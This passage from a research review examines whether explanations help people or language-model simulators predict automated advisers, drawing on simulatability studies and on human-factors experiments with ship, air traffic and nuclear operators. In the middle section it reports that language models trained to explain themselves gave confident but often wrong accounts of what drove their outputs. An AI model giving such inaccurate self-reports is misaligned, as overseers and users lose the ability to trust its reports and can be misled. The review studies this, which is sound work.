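Hong and Roth compared explanations that the targets wrote themselves with feature attributions turned into sentences. For the attributions, a program altered parts of the passage to find the sentence or word that most affected the answer, then inserted it into a fixed template. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
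|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The attribution picked out useful sentences. The sentence it selected raised accuracy on Llama by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a randomly chosen one. Fluent prose helped very little, so a vendor shouldn't assume that polishing an explanation makes it more predictive.

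Adding a word to the sentence reduced the gain for every target, which is odd because the longer version contains everything in the shorter one. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama trials with a different simulator, DeepSeek-R1, each version added only 3.9 points, while reasoning still added 17.9. The value of the sentence therefore depended heavily on the simulator.

It is also unclear whether the simulator was given the passage. Hong and Roth's formal description of the test includes it, but the prompt templates they print have no field for it, and a simulator that had the passage would have been unlikely to produce a false founding date of 1890. If the passage was missing, quoting a sentence from it supplied facts needed to answer the follow-up question, while a single word such as "Arthur" supplied almost none. The ranking would then partly reflect how much of the passage each format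 revealed.

The ranking may not hold for other questions either. In Hong and Roth's January study, which used general-knowledge questions without a passage, justifications written after the answer helped simulators slightly more than reasoning written before it. In the June study, reasoning helped five to seven times as much as justifications did.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) compared three kinds of highlighting on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and checking a claim against evidence. Sun highlighted single words, pairs of words linking the two texts, or pairs of phrases, and kept the number of highlighted words equal across the three kinds. Rather than prompting a general-purpose language model, Sun trained small networks of the same design as the target model to copy its outputs, some with highlights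 and some without. Phrase pairs helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points on F1, a score similar to accuracy.

Phrase pairs helped prediction most but never scored best on comprehensiveness, the deletion test of faithfulness. A plant that chose its explanations by that test alone would have rejected phrase pairs.

Sun's networks received highlights on the test inputs too, which Hase and Bansal had avoided because an explanation can reveal the output. Sun argues that highlights add no information to the input, but the choice of which words to highlight can itself be a clue. If a highlight links "sleeping" in one sentence to "running" in the other, the target model probably classified the pair as a contradiction. Other chapters of the thesis use highlights to guide written explanations. Human raters generally found the resulting explanations less redundant and more helpful, but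 the thesis does not report whether they made the model easier to predict.

### The shortcut problem

Like a human participant, a simulator can predict a model's output by solving the task itself. To predict whether a classifier will label a film review positive, it can judge the review itself, which is easier than working out from the explanations how the classifier treats such reviews. If it does so, a high score shows that the simulator can judge film reviews but gives little evidence about the quality of the explanations.

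*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) tested four simulators of up to 15 billion parameters on classifiers for six sets of texts, including film reviews, news stories and short biographies. Like Hase and Bansal, it balanced the test inputs between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. In the full version of the test, a simulator received 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts without explanations.

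If $a$ is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator predicts, and $r$ is the share of its errors that the simulator predicts, then

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}r$$

A simulator that always gives the true answer has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, so it scores 50 per cent. But on several sets of texts, simulators scored above 70 per cent when they knew only the names of the classes and had seen no examples, outputs or explanations. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $r$ must have been at least 0.4, so they reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. Presumably some texts are ambiguous enough to mislead both models in the same way. Balancing the test inputs therefore doesn't fully remove the shortcut.

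The shortcut was even clearer on one set of film reviews. The simulators had been asked to predict the classifier's output, but they nearly always gave the review's true sentiment, whether or not they had explanations. Because the classifier was often wrong, they matched it only 45 to 53 per cent of the time.

Explanations made little difference overall. Three of the four simulators typically gained one to three points from lists of the concepts the classifier used, and less or nothing from feature attributions or written reasons. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. The content of an explanation could also make no difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed only "Scholarship", "Professor" and similar words as evidence against that class. Simulators averaged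 71.2 per cent with either explanation.

The researchers don't claim to have proved that simulators ignore explanations, since the explanations might have contained little useful information. They also didn't test large models or models that reason before answering. A stronger simulator might use explanations better, but it would also solve the task better without them.

### Do the controls work?

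The simplest remedy is to tell the simulator to copy the classifier even when they disagree, but this generally lowered the scores in the September experiments.

Another remedy is to hide the class names. If the choices are "Class_1" and "Class_2" instead of "dentist" and "surgeon", a simulator can't answer from general knowledge alone and has to learn from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class is which. A dummy explanation that consisted only of class names demonstrated this. It "explained" the output "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". The dummy was worth 0.2 points when the names were visible and 13.8 when they were hidden, which was 2.2 more than the best genuine method.

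Hiding the names therefore replaces one shortcut with another, but the dummy explanation is still a useful check, because a genuine explanation that does no better may only be revealing the names. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also recommends unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several simulators and many cases in which the target is wrong. Explanations made the clearest difference when the classifier had to separate similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which the simulators couldn't easily do on their own.

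Hong and Roth used a particularly informative control. They gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers:

| Target | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +19.0 and +22.8 |
| Mistral | +18.4 | +16.3 and +17.4 |
| Qwen | +22.3 | +20.1 and +21.8 |

On average, the wrong model's reasoning produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the question, and only a small part from information about the particular model. Hong and Roth reach much the same conclusion. Without the wrong-model control, the 24-point gain would look like strong evidence that Llama's reasoning reveals how Llama behaves.

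They also ran a test in which no explanation was available during prediction. They trained a small student model to imitate each target, either from its answers alone or from its answers and explanations, then tested it on new questions. This is closer to the situation of the compressor operator, who must learn from past explanations to predict the next recommendation. Training on reasoning improved the student's predictions by 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral. Training on the most influential sentence changed them by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, although the same sentences had improved GPT-5-mini's predictions by 10 to 17 points.

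### When a better simulator gets worse predictions

The shortcut makes explanations look irrelevant because the simulator can manage without them. Explanations can also do harm. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models, mostly from real conversations, and looked for its causes by editing the prompts and running the models again. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a line of code returned whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

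Each experiment gives a prediction question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the inputs would change Gemma's description. The researchers counted the answer as yes if an edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the change was at most 15 points. They left out the cases in between.

They then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. The smaller model was trained on 21,780 investigations and the larger on 33,922, each listing likely causes and the experiments that supported them. Five simulators, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the results of edits from other investigations, with and without the trained models' explanations.

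Before training, the models' explanations helped none of the simulators. After training, they helped the weak simulators and misled the strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the style the models had acquired. The models now confidently named specific changes that would alter their behaviour, and were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation could replace a correct prediction with an incorrect one, while weak simulators had fewer correct predictions to lose.

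A separate test shows that the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had learned little about what caused its verdicts. A user described a dispute, gave an opinion about who was at fault and asked for a verdict. After training, the model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82 per cent of cases where it had made no difference. Before training, it almost never mentioned the opinion. The larger model did better, attributing its verdict to the opinion in 61 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed it and 31 per cent where it had not.

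The researchers also gave strong simulators the output of three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the simulators' results over those from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool, which describes internal activity in plain words, explicitly linked the two in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where an edit mattered. In one example, a model asked to look up a streamer's goals chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The tool's descriptions suggested that the name came from the model's knowledge of famous streamers, but the model had copied a default setting from elsewhere in the prompt. Opus had given this as the likely explanation before it received the tool's output.

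Training worked better when the researchers asked for predictions instead of explanations. After training on about 37,000 and 40,000 yes-or-no questions about edits to their prompts, the two Qwen models could predict their own behaviour about as well as Opus could. A small model trained on data about another predicted that model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so the ability doesn't seem to come from introspection.

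### Do automated scores match human ones?

Several findings suggest that simulators can substitute for people. Sun calls automated scores a reliable proxy, citing work by Pruthi and colleagues (2022) that found a positive correlation with human results, but Sun did not test this again with people. Hong and Roth cite evidence that language models approximate human judgements, but much of it concerns rating the quality of chatbots' answers rather than predicting them. The September results also roughly match Hase and Bansal's, since neither simulators nor students gained much from LIME on text, though the two groups may have failed to benefit for different reasons.

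The most direct comparison is in Hong and Roth's January study, and its results are discouraging. Explanations helped the weaker simulator far more than they helped people, and the two agreed on only about 60 per cent of yes-or-no predictions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In their June study, Hong and Roth say it is an open question how closely simulators match human thinking.

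Simulators' predictions also differ from each other, so they can't all match people's. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made exactly the same prediction in 53 per cent of trials with Llama's reasoning and in 29 per cent with the most influential sentence. In the September experiments, three of the simulators agreed on about 85 per cent of predictions, but possibly only because they used the same shortcut.

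The evidence is therefore too weak to treat a simulator's score as an estimate of a human score. A simulator might still rank explanations in roughly the right order, which is enough for some uses, but nobody has shown that it does so for operators.

### What a plant could use a simulator for

None of these simulators read compressor data, and none had to act on a prediction. A language model also reads every line of an explanation at any hour, whereas an operator might only glance at it between alarms. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their results with those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that models' explanations of themselves helped prediction when the decisions concerned tables of data. Advising from a few dozen sensor readings is more like those tasks than like an open conversation, so the more negative results may not carry over.

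The shortcut probably carries over. A language model could use general knowledge from its training, such as that a hot compressor may need a lower load, to predict many recommendations without learning anything about the adviser. Operators can make the same mistake, and Schuff and colleagues suspected that their participants did. But an operator's knowledge of her own machine differs from a language model's general knowledge, so the two may make wrong predictions in different cases.

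Simulators are still a sensible way to screen many explanation formats. A vendor with 40 possible layouts can't test them all on the night shift. It can run the adviser on thousands of altered readings, record its recommendations, and see which layouts help several simulators predict them. It could also swap in explanations from an adviser with different thresholds. If these help just as much, the simulator is learning about compressors in general. The vendor could then test the three or four most promising layouts on operators, along with one or two that did not help the simulators, in case people who know the machine can use them.

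Simulators can also help find faults in explanations, even if they don't resemble people. If an explanation makes a strong simulator's predictions worse, the explanation may contain a false claim about what would change the output. An engineer can check the claim by running the adviser. If a simulator can answer every test question without an explanation, the questions are too easy to use with operators, and the vendor learns this before paying for a study.

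Some questions don't require a simulator or an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to their models could run the edited prompt. Similarly, a vendor could give the operator a "what if" field in which she types 109 °C and sees what the adviser would recommend. This would answer only the questions she thinks to ask and has time to type, so it would not replace an explanation that warned her about wet gas.

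A simulator's score should not be used to certify that operators can predict the adviser. In the January study, GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate. A vendor that tested the same explanations only on simulators would have seen a large gain in accuracy and no sign of the overconfidence.

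## Simulator studies with professional operators

In these studies, professional operators work at a simulated ship's bridge, radar screen or control room while an automated system does part of the job. Most of the researchers come from human factors, the discipline that fits equipment to its users, and they seldom test explanations as such. They want to know whether operators still follow what is happening and can step in when the automation makes a mistake.

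### Situation awareness and the transparency model

Human factors researchers call this situation awareness. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), a survey of 100 studies of autonomous ships, defines it by the same three levels that Speith and colleagues cite: perceiving, comprehending and projecting. If the compressor's discharge temperature is 112 °C and rising, an operator with situation awareness perceives the reading, comprehends that the cooler is not removing heat fast enough, and projects that the temperature will pass 115 °C within ten minutes.

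In 2014 Chen and colleagues turned these levels into a design model for military staff who work with automated agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal with some independence. In their model of agent transparency, the interface has a layer for each level. On the compressor adviser, the layers might read:

- Level 1, what it is doing: "Recommending a 10 per cent cut."
- Level 2, why: "Discharge temperature is high and the cooler is at its limit."
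- Level 3, what it expects: "Temperature falls to 108 °C in fifteen minutes. Confidence: moderate."

The second level of situation awareness roughly matches understandability and the third predictability, but situation awareness covers the whole situation, whereas the two properties concern the system. A navigator may correctly predict where six other ships will be in ten minutes and still not know how her own collision-avoidance system will respond to them.

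The model also puts the system's next action at an unexpectedly low level. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises Level 1, the lowest, as containing goals, intentions and proposed actions, and Level 3, the highest, as containing the outcomes that would follow. When a system gives advice, its intended action is therefore usually at Level 1. Designers don't apply the levels consistently. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the American nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found the same kind of content at different levels in different interfaces, including interfaces from the laboratory that developed the model.

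The third problem is that an operator who reads the next action off a screen has not predicted it. Hase and Bansal withheld explanations of their test inputs for this reason. A display that reads "turning to starboard in two minutes" makes the present encounter easier to anticipate, but the navigator may learn nothing from it about the next one. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, make a similar distinction. They classify announcing the next action as transparency and reserve the term explainability for clarifying it.

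### Freezing the simulation

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Applied to a ship, it works like this:

1. The researcher starts a traffic scenario and freezes it at a moment the navigator can't foresee.
2. The screens go blank.
3. The navigator answers questions at each level, such as where the nearest vessel is, which of the two ships must give way, and what will happen next.
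4. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record and restarts the scenario.

Asking an operator "What will the collision-avoidance system do next?" in the middle of a task is a forward simulation test. Many studies ask mainly about the traffic or the mission, so a high score in them does not necessarily mean that the operator could predict the automation.

A simpler method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people afterwards how aware they felt. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, nine of which measured situation awareness. In the one experiment that used both SAGAT and SART, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. They suggest that SART may actually measure people's confidence in their own awareness. Schuff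 and colleagues found a similar gap between how predictable a program felt and how well people predicted it.

Researchers also record how quickly operators respond and whether they accept good advice and reject bad advice. They mostly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. Some add eye tracking, assuming that longer fixations mean more processing.

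*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of the wider field, found that studies relied more often on subjective measures, such as users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, than on objective ones. The review lists seven factors that influence human-AI interaction, one of which is explainability and interpretability. Predictability isn't on the list, but another factor includes a mismatch between users' expectations and their experience, which is close to it.

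### Ships that avoid collisions by themselves

Koen van de Merwe's doctoral project, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, is the most thorough work on ships. He and his colleagues first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they need to avoid collisions. Workshops with five navigators then helped shape the layers of an interface for a supervised collision-avoidance system. Finally, 34 navigators took part in a controlled experiment on the effects of system transparency and traffic complexity. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

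That result is encouraging, because the obvious fear is that extra layers overload people, but it does not prove that they add no burden. Even if all 34 navigators had used both a plain and a layered display, a standard test would have had only about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and would usually have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a laboratory study with novices, counts van de Merwe's experiment among those that generally support transparency, but also cites it when urging care in time-critical tasks such as navigation.

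*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from nautical students and licensed navigators. The study tested layers of information that used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of what the system was doing. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, but the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. An informative display may make it easier to watch passively, which could be a serious problem for supervisors whose job is to intervene.

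Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tested explanations of a more specific kind. Their system simulates many possible manoeuvres, gives each a cost made up of several parts, and proposes the cheapest. The explanation compares the proposal $\tau^*$ with an alternative $\tau'$ and mentions only the part $f$ on which the proposal does best by comparison:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f}\,\left[f(\tau^*) - f(\tau')\right]$$

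With invented numbers and only three of the parts, the calculation might look like this:

| Part of the cost | Turn to starboard (proposed) | Hold course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 12 | −10 |
| Breaking the collision rules | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Leaving the planned course | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Total | 7 | 16 | −9 |

The turn's largest benefit is a lower collision risk, so the navigator would read that the turn keeps a greater distance from the other ship. This explanation is short and true, but it compares two actions in one situation, whereas a predictive explanation compares the system's actions in two situations. The navigator doesn't learn how far away the other ship would have to be for the system to hold its course.

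Four experienced deck officers watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. They rated the explanations useful, particularly for understanding the system's reasoning. They were less sure that the information was sufficient for their decision, and their answers suggested extra workload. One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the plotted trajectory was enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. None of the officers worked without explanations, so the study can't show whether having them improved the decisions.

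The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, with two ships approaching head-on. The officers wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules, but the system couldn't communicate with anyone. They understood the proposal well enough to see that this option was missing, so a fuller explanation of the proposal would not have given them what they wanted.

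*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) is a larger survey that used still pictures instead of a simulator. Its 66 respondents came from the maritime sector, and about half were captains or officers of the watch. They described what they would do in a close encounter, then saw an assistant's decision with scores for the importance of speed and rudder. Most found the output easy to understand, and most disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. The assistant was always correct and the respondents had generally judged the situations correctly themselves, so they had little reason to change their plans. The survey therefore could not show whether the scores would help anyone catch a mistake.

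Survey respondents who agreed more strongly that "The outputs of the assistant are very predictable" tended to give lower ratings on other items, such as whether the explanations helped and whether the decision was useful. Jirak and colleagues reversed the scoring of the predictability item to make it fit the scale. Perhaps some seafarers took "very predictable" to mean that the assistant told them nothing new. Whatever the reason, a plant that added such ratings into one score for "explanation quality" would lose the distinction its operators had made between predictability and helpfulness.

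### Advice for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and several European projects have built AI systems that suggest how to resolve a conflict between two flight paths. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes two simulations that one of these projects, MAHALO, ran with 20 and 16 controllers. The controllers first managed traffic by themselves, which showed the researchers how each one preferred to resolve conflicts. In the main experiment, the AI's advice followed the controller's own style, the group's average style or a calculated optimum. The advice appeared as a line for the new heading and speed, as that line with a diagram of the feasible solutions, or as the line and diagram with a written explanation.

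Controllers responded more positively to advice that matched their own preferred separation distance. The researchers found no overall effect of transparency, although its effect depended on the style of the advice. The diagram and text together therefore had less effect than matching the advice to controllers' preferences.

Advice that matches how a controller usually solves a conflict needs little explanation because she can predict it. This may be why personalisation worked, but it would also be a weakness, because such advice is easy to accept even when her habit is a bad one. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of success unless the researcher also knows which advice should have been accepted.

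*Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) describes a sister project, ARTIMATION, which compared displays called Black Box, Heat Map and Storytelling. The Heat Map showed which trajectories the algorithm had explored and how good they were. Storytelling previewed the solution step by step and explained the alternatives. Controllers preferred the Black Box because they were short of time. They thought the other displays would be useful in initial training and wanted them hidden but available during real operations.

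The "Black Box" display still showed the proposed solution and the instructions for carrying it out, so its name is a little misleading. The controllers wanted to know what the system proposed, but could do without the reasons while they were busy.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent with a replayable history that links each conflict to the strategy chosen and the resulting change of plan. The designers consider this history essential for validation but too much for routine operations, which is a design judgement rather than an experimental result. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues had controllers watch two types of agent handle simulated traffic. The controllers found the transparency techniques helpful "to some extent", and seeing how the agents made decisions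 was an essential foundation for their trust. These findings are preliminary and concern trust, but a controller may trust an agent without being able to predict its next instruction.

### Nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and colleagues say that in highly automated plants, operators must be able to understand and predict the automation's behaviour, and owners and regulators must be able to trace the causes of a failure. Two of these researchers tested the first requirement in three simulator experiments, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). The participants were licensed control room operators, which is unusual in this literature.

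In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components, and the operators ran the plant and dealt with faults. In the third, an agent took over whole procedures and carried out a cold start-up of the plant while the operators supervised. Van de Merwe and colleagues give the results in some detail:

| | Individual components (experiments 1 and 2) | Whole procedures (experiment 3) |
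|---|---|---|
| What the transparent version added | Automatic activity shown beside each component, separate monitoring displays, and spoken as well as visual messages | Two separate displays of the agent's past, current and coming actions, and any alerts |
| Situation awareness | Better only when messages also said why equipment had failed | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Performance | Faster responses to faults, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No difference in goals achieved |
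| Adverse effects | None reported | Fewer deviations detected, fewer checks of plant information |

The third experiment is the clearest adverse result with professionals. The new displays listed what the agent was about to do, which should have made it more predictable. Operators without the displays had to work out the state of the plant from its temperatures, pressures and flows. Those with the displays did no better at the task, checked the plant less and noticed fewer deviations. They may have watched the agent instead of the reactor. If a compressor adviser had a large, clear panel, an operator might likewise watch the panel and miss a drifting pressure gauge.

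Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be careful about extending the transparency principle from components to agents. That is sensible, but the experiments also differed in where the information appeared. Some of the earlier displays put it next to the component it described, where operators were already looking, while the agent's activities appeared on separate screens. This placement may have mattered as much as the type of automation, and moving a panel is much easier than redesigning an agent.

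The gain in situation awareness in the second experiment also calls for some caution, because the operators rated their own awareness with SART. The explanations of failures may have made them more confident rather than better informed. The faster responses and better detection in the component experiments are stronger evidence because they don't depend on self-ratings.

### Workload, time and reliance

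Only two experiments in the 2022 review found that extra information increased workload. In one, people's eyes stayed longer on the more transparent display. In the other, the increase came mainly from the questionnaire's item on physical demand, even though participants did the task sitting at a screen. The researchers thought that participants had counted the additional reading as physical effort. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction, perhaps because people could read several facts from the display instead of having to remember them.

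In the review, transparency had conflicting effects on operators' speed. It made them faster at responding to component faults and at judging plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission, but slower at deciding on plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. An average is not much help to a plant, because ten more seconds of reading matter little if a recommendation stays valid for five minutes but would use up all the available time during a surge.

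*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. Transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed, and it raised situation awareness. It also made people depend more on the automation, which is good when the automation is right. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues note that higher transparency usually makes people use automation more accurately but can also bias them towards agreeing with it.

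Both can happen at once, because accuracy combines two kinds of decision. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and an operator judges them with a plain display and then with a fuller one:

| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted (of 90) | 78 | 88 |
| Bad recommendations refused (of 10) | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 91 |
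| Bad recommendations accepted | 4 | 7 |

The operator's accuracy rises by seven points, but the number of bad recommendations she accepts nearly doubles. If accepting a bad recommendation can wreck the machine and refusing a good one only wastes some fuel, the fuller display is worse. Researchers can detect this only if they report decisions about good and bad recommendations separately. At least one of the reviewed experiments did, and found that transparency improved both, so overreliance isn't inevitable. However, its participants only had to choose between plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, while a night-shift operator has other work to do at the same time.

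The evidence for the transparency model is also weaker than its popularity suggests. Skraaning and colleagues found that performance in its validation studies sometimes failed to improve from one transparency level to the next, and that effects on workload were weak or limited to parts of the workload questionnaire. They describe the effects on situation awareness in one study as small but report them as 0.6 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that transparency accounts for all the variation. Effects of that size would be very large, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

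### Few experts and scripted events

Only four of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used people with relevant expertise, and two of those four used ordinary car drivers. Twelve used students or members of the public, and the participants' backgrounds were unspecified in one. Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, so studies that use them tend to be small. *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* studied how seven experienced navigators reacted when another vessel behaved unexpectedly.

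A small group is good at finding problems. If 30 per cent of navigators would have trouble with a feature of a display, the chance that at least one of four will is $1 - 0.7^4$, about 76 per cent. Jose and colleagues learned from only four officers that their system's inability to negotiate was a problem. Estimating how common something is takes many more people. If only half of all navigators liked an explanation, all four people in a sample would still like it about 6 per cent of the time ($0.5^4$), and volunteers trying something new probably judge it more favourably than the average navigator would.

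Students cannot easily stand in for professional operators. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* compares how 71 students and two groups of nuclear operators, one of 18 and one of 30, responded to workload in simulators. The students were about 20 years old on average, and the operator groups about 46 and 56. The older operators also used a different simulator with different controls. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any difference in the groups' responses is due to expertise.

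In a scripted scenario, every participant faces the same event, so differences between displays are easier to interpret, and researchers can include emergencies that would be unacceptable on a real ship. But the script also limits which failures can occur. In the study by Jose and colleagues, the sea was calm, the system knew the exact position of every other ship, those ships sailed in straight lines, and the officers could pause and rewind the video. An explanation that works under these conditions might still fail when a radar echo is false, which is the case an operator most needs to recognise.

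Operators' long experience with automation is even harder to simulate, because no session can reproduce months of uneventful operation. Human factors researchers describe an automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene successfully.

### Showing intentions or showing reasons

The 2022 review doesn't establish whether a designer with room for only one line on the screen should show what the system is about to do or why, because all 17 experiments added information cumulatively. When the most transparent version did best, the last item added might have been responsible by itself, or it might have worked only in combination with the earlier information.

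In the second nuclear experiment, operators who were told which equipment had failed and why reported better awareness than those who were told only which equipment had failed. This supports giving reasons, at least for faults and as measured by self-ratings. In an experiment with a small robot, adding the purpose of a turn ("in order to avoid a collision") to a message about the obstacle and the turn made no difference to awareness, but most people would have guessed the purpose. Displays of a drone's past, present or projected flight path improved awareness, but this result does not isolate the effect of the projected path.

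Operators, however, tended to prefer seeing what the system intended to do over seeing its reasons. Navigators liked layers that looked ahead, and controllers under time pressure wanted the proposed solution without the reasoning. One of the four deck officers found the plotted course sufficient in a simple encounter. But the nuclear operators who could see a list of the agent's upcoming actions did not measurably benefit from it. A reasonable default would be to show the intended action where the operator is already looking and keep the reasons one click away, though this is based more on professionals' preferences than on their performance.

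None of these studies with professionals cleanly separated the effect of showing the intended action from the effect of showing the reasons. That would take four displays: neither, the intended action alone, the reasons alone, and both. For the compressor adviser, the researcher would also need a final forward simulation test with all four displays switched off, because an operator who had only been reading the adviser's intentions off the screen would then have no basis for predicting them.

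## Interviews with industrial users and investigations of accidents

In simulators, professional operators tended to prefer seeing what a system intended to do over seeing its reasons, but people in industry who are interviewed about AI mostly ask for reasons. This may be partly because most of the interview studies set out to learn what explanations people wanted rather than whether they could tell what a system would do next.

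A compressor operator might want three kinds of information about an AI advisory system: why it recommended a cut (a reason), whether it still works in wet gas (a limit of validity), and what it will recommend if the temperature rises another two degrees (a prediction of its behaviour).

### Operators in mines, mills and power plants

Process industries, such as pulp making and mineral processing, turn raw materials into products in a mostly continuous flow. EXPLAIN, a European research project on AI for these industries, ran from 2022 to 2025. *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by ITEA, the programme behind the project, lists eight use cases and 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Researchers observed and interviewed staff at their workplaces, built prototypes and tried them out with users. The project aimed to increase acceptance of AI, which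 ITEA says industry rarely trusts, partly because nobody explains it.

The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, lists the main interview questions. They cover the risks of the process, whether existing systems are always correct, which parts of them are hard to understand, and what people think of suggestions that come with explanations. None is about whether operators can anticipate what an AI system will do. The guidebook also recommends a nine-item scale on which users rate whether an explanation was clear, complete and useful, and whether it helped them understand how and why the tool worked. No item covers whether they can then predict what the tool will do.

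In the guidebook, users mostly ask for the reasons behind a system's output. Power plant operators who tried an anomaly detector rated feature importance as its most helpful part, because a colleague in the field would then know where to look for the fault. Inspectors of circuit boards wanted to know which quality criterion a board had failed and where the defect was in the picture. These reasons are more useful than the ones on the compressor adviser's bar chart. When a system detects faults, the operator can often work out what to check next from the reason for an alarm.

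Operators also needed to know a model's limits. The guidebook repeatedly recommends showing how uncertain a prediction is, though users varied in how well they understood the shaded band that one prototype used for this. Inspectors wanted to know who had labelled the training data and when the developers had last updated the model. The guidebook gives no counts for these requests, so it can't show which was most common.

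The closest thing to advance notice of what the AI system would do was a "what if" view, in which operators could explore how different actions might affect the process. In a pulp digester, where wood chips cook, a change can take several hours to show. But this view would predict the plant's behavior, not the AI system's. The power plant operators insisted that the AI should only raise alerts and leave the decisions to them. Users have less reason to worry about what a system will do next if it can't act by itself.

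One on-site study found a misunderstanding that operators were unlikely to notice themselves. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) showed a forecasting dashboard to eight control room operators at a copper mine and six at a pulp mill. The model predicted copper recovery at the mine and Kappa, a measure of pulp quality, at the mill, but it could not change anything in either plant. Most participants thought that it adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the results, and a few believed that it directly changed the chemical dosing or the cooking conditions. The participants were used to automatic controls that did this.

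Someone who mistakes a forecast for a controller may wait for it to correct the process, which it doesn't do. The dashboard's explanations did not prevent this mistake and may have encouraged it. They mainly showed feature importance, which participants with little knowledge of AI commonly read as a list of causes. At the mill, people were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, although the last value of a slowly changing quantity usually predicts the next one well. At the mine, the list included the day of the month, which operators don't use to run the process.

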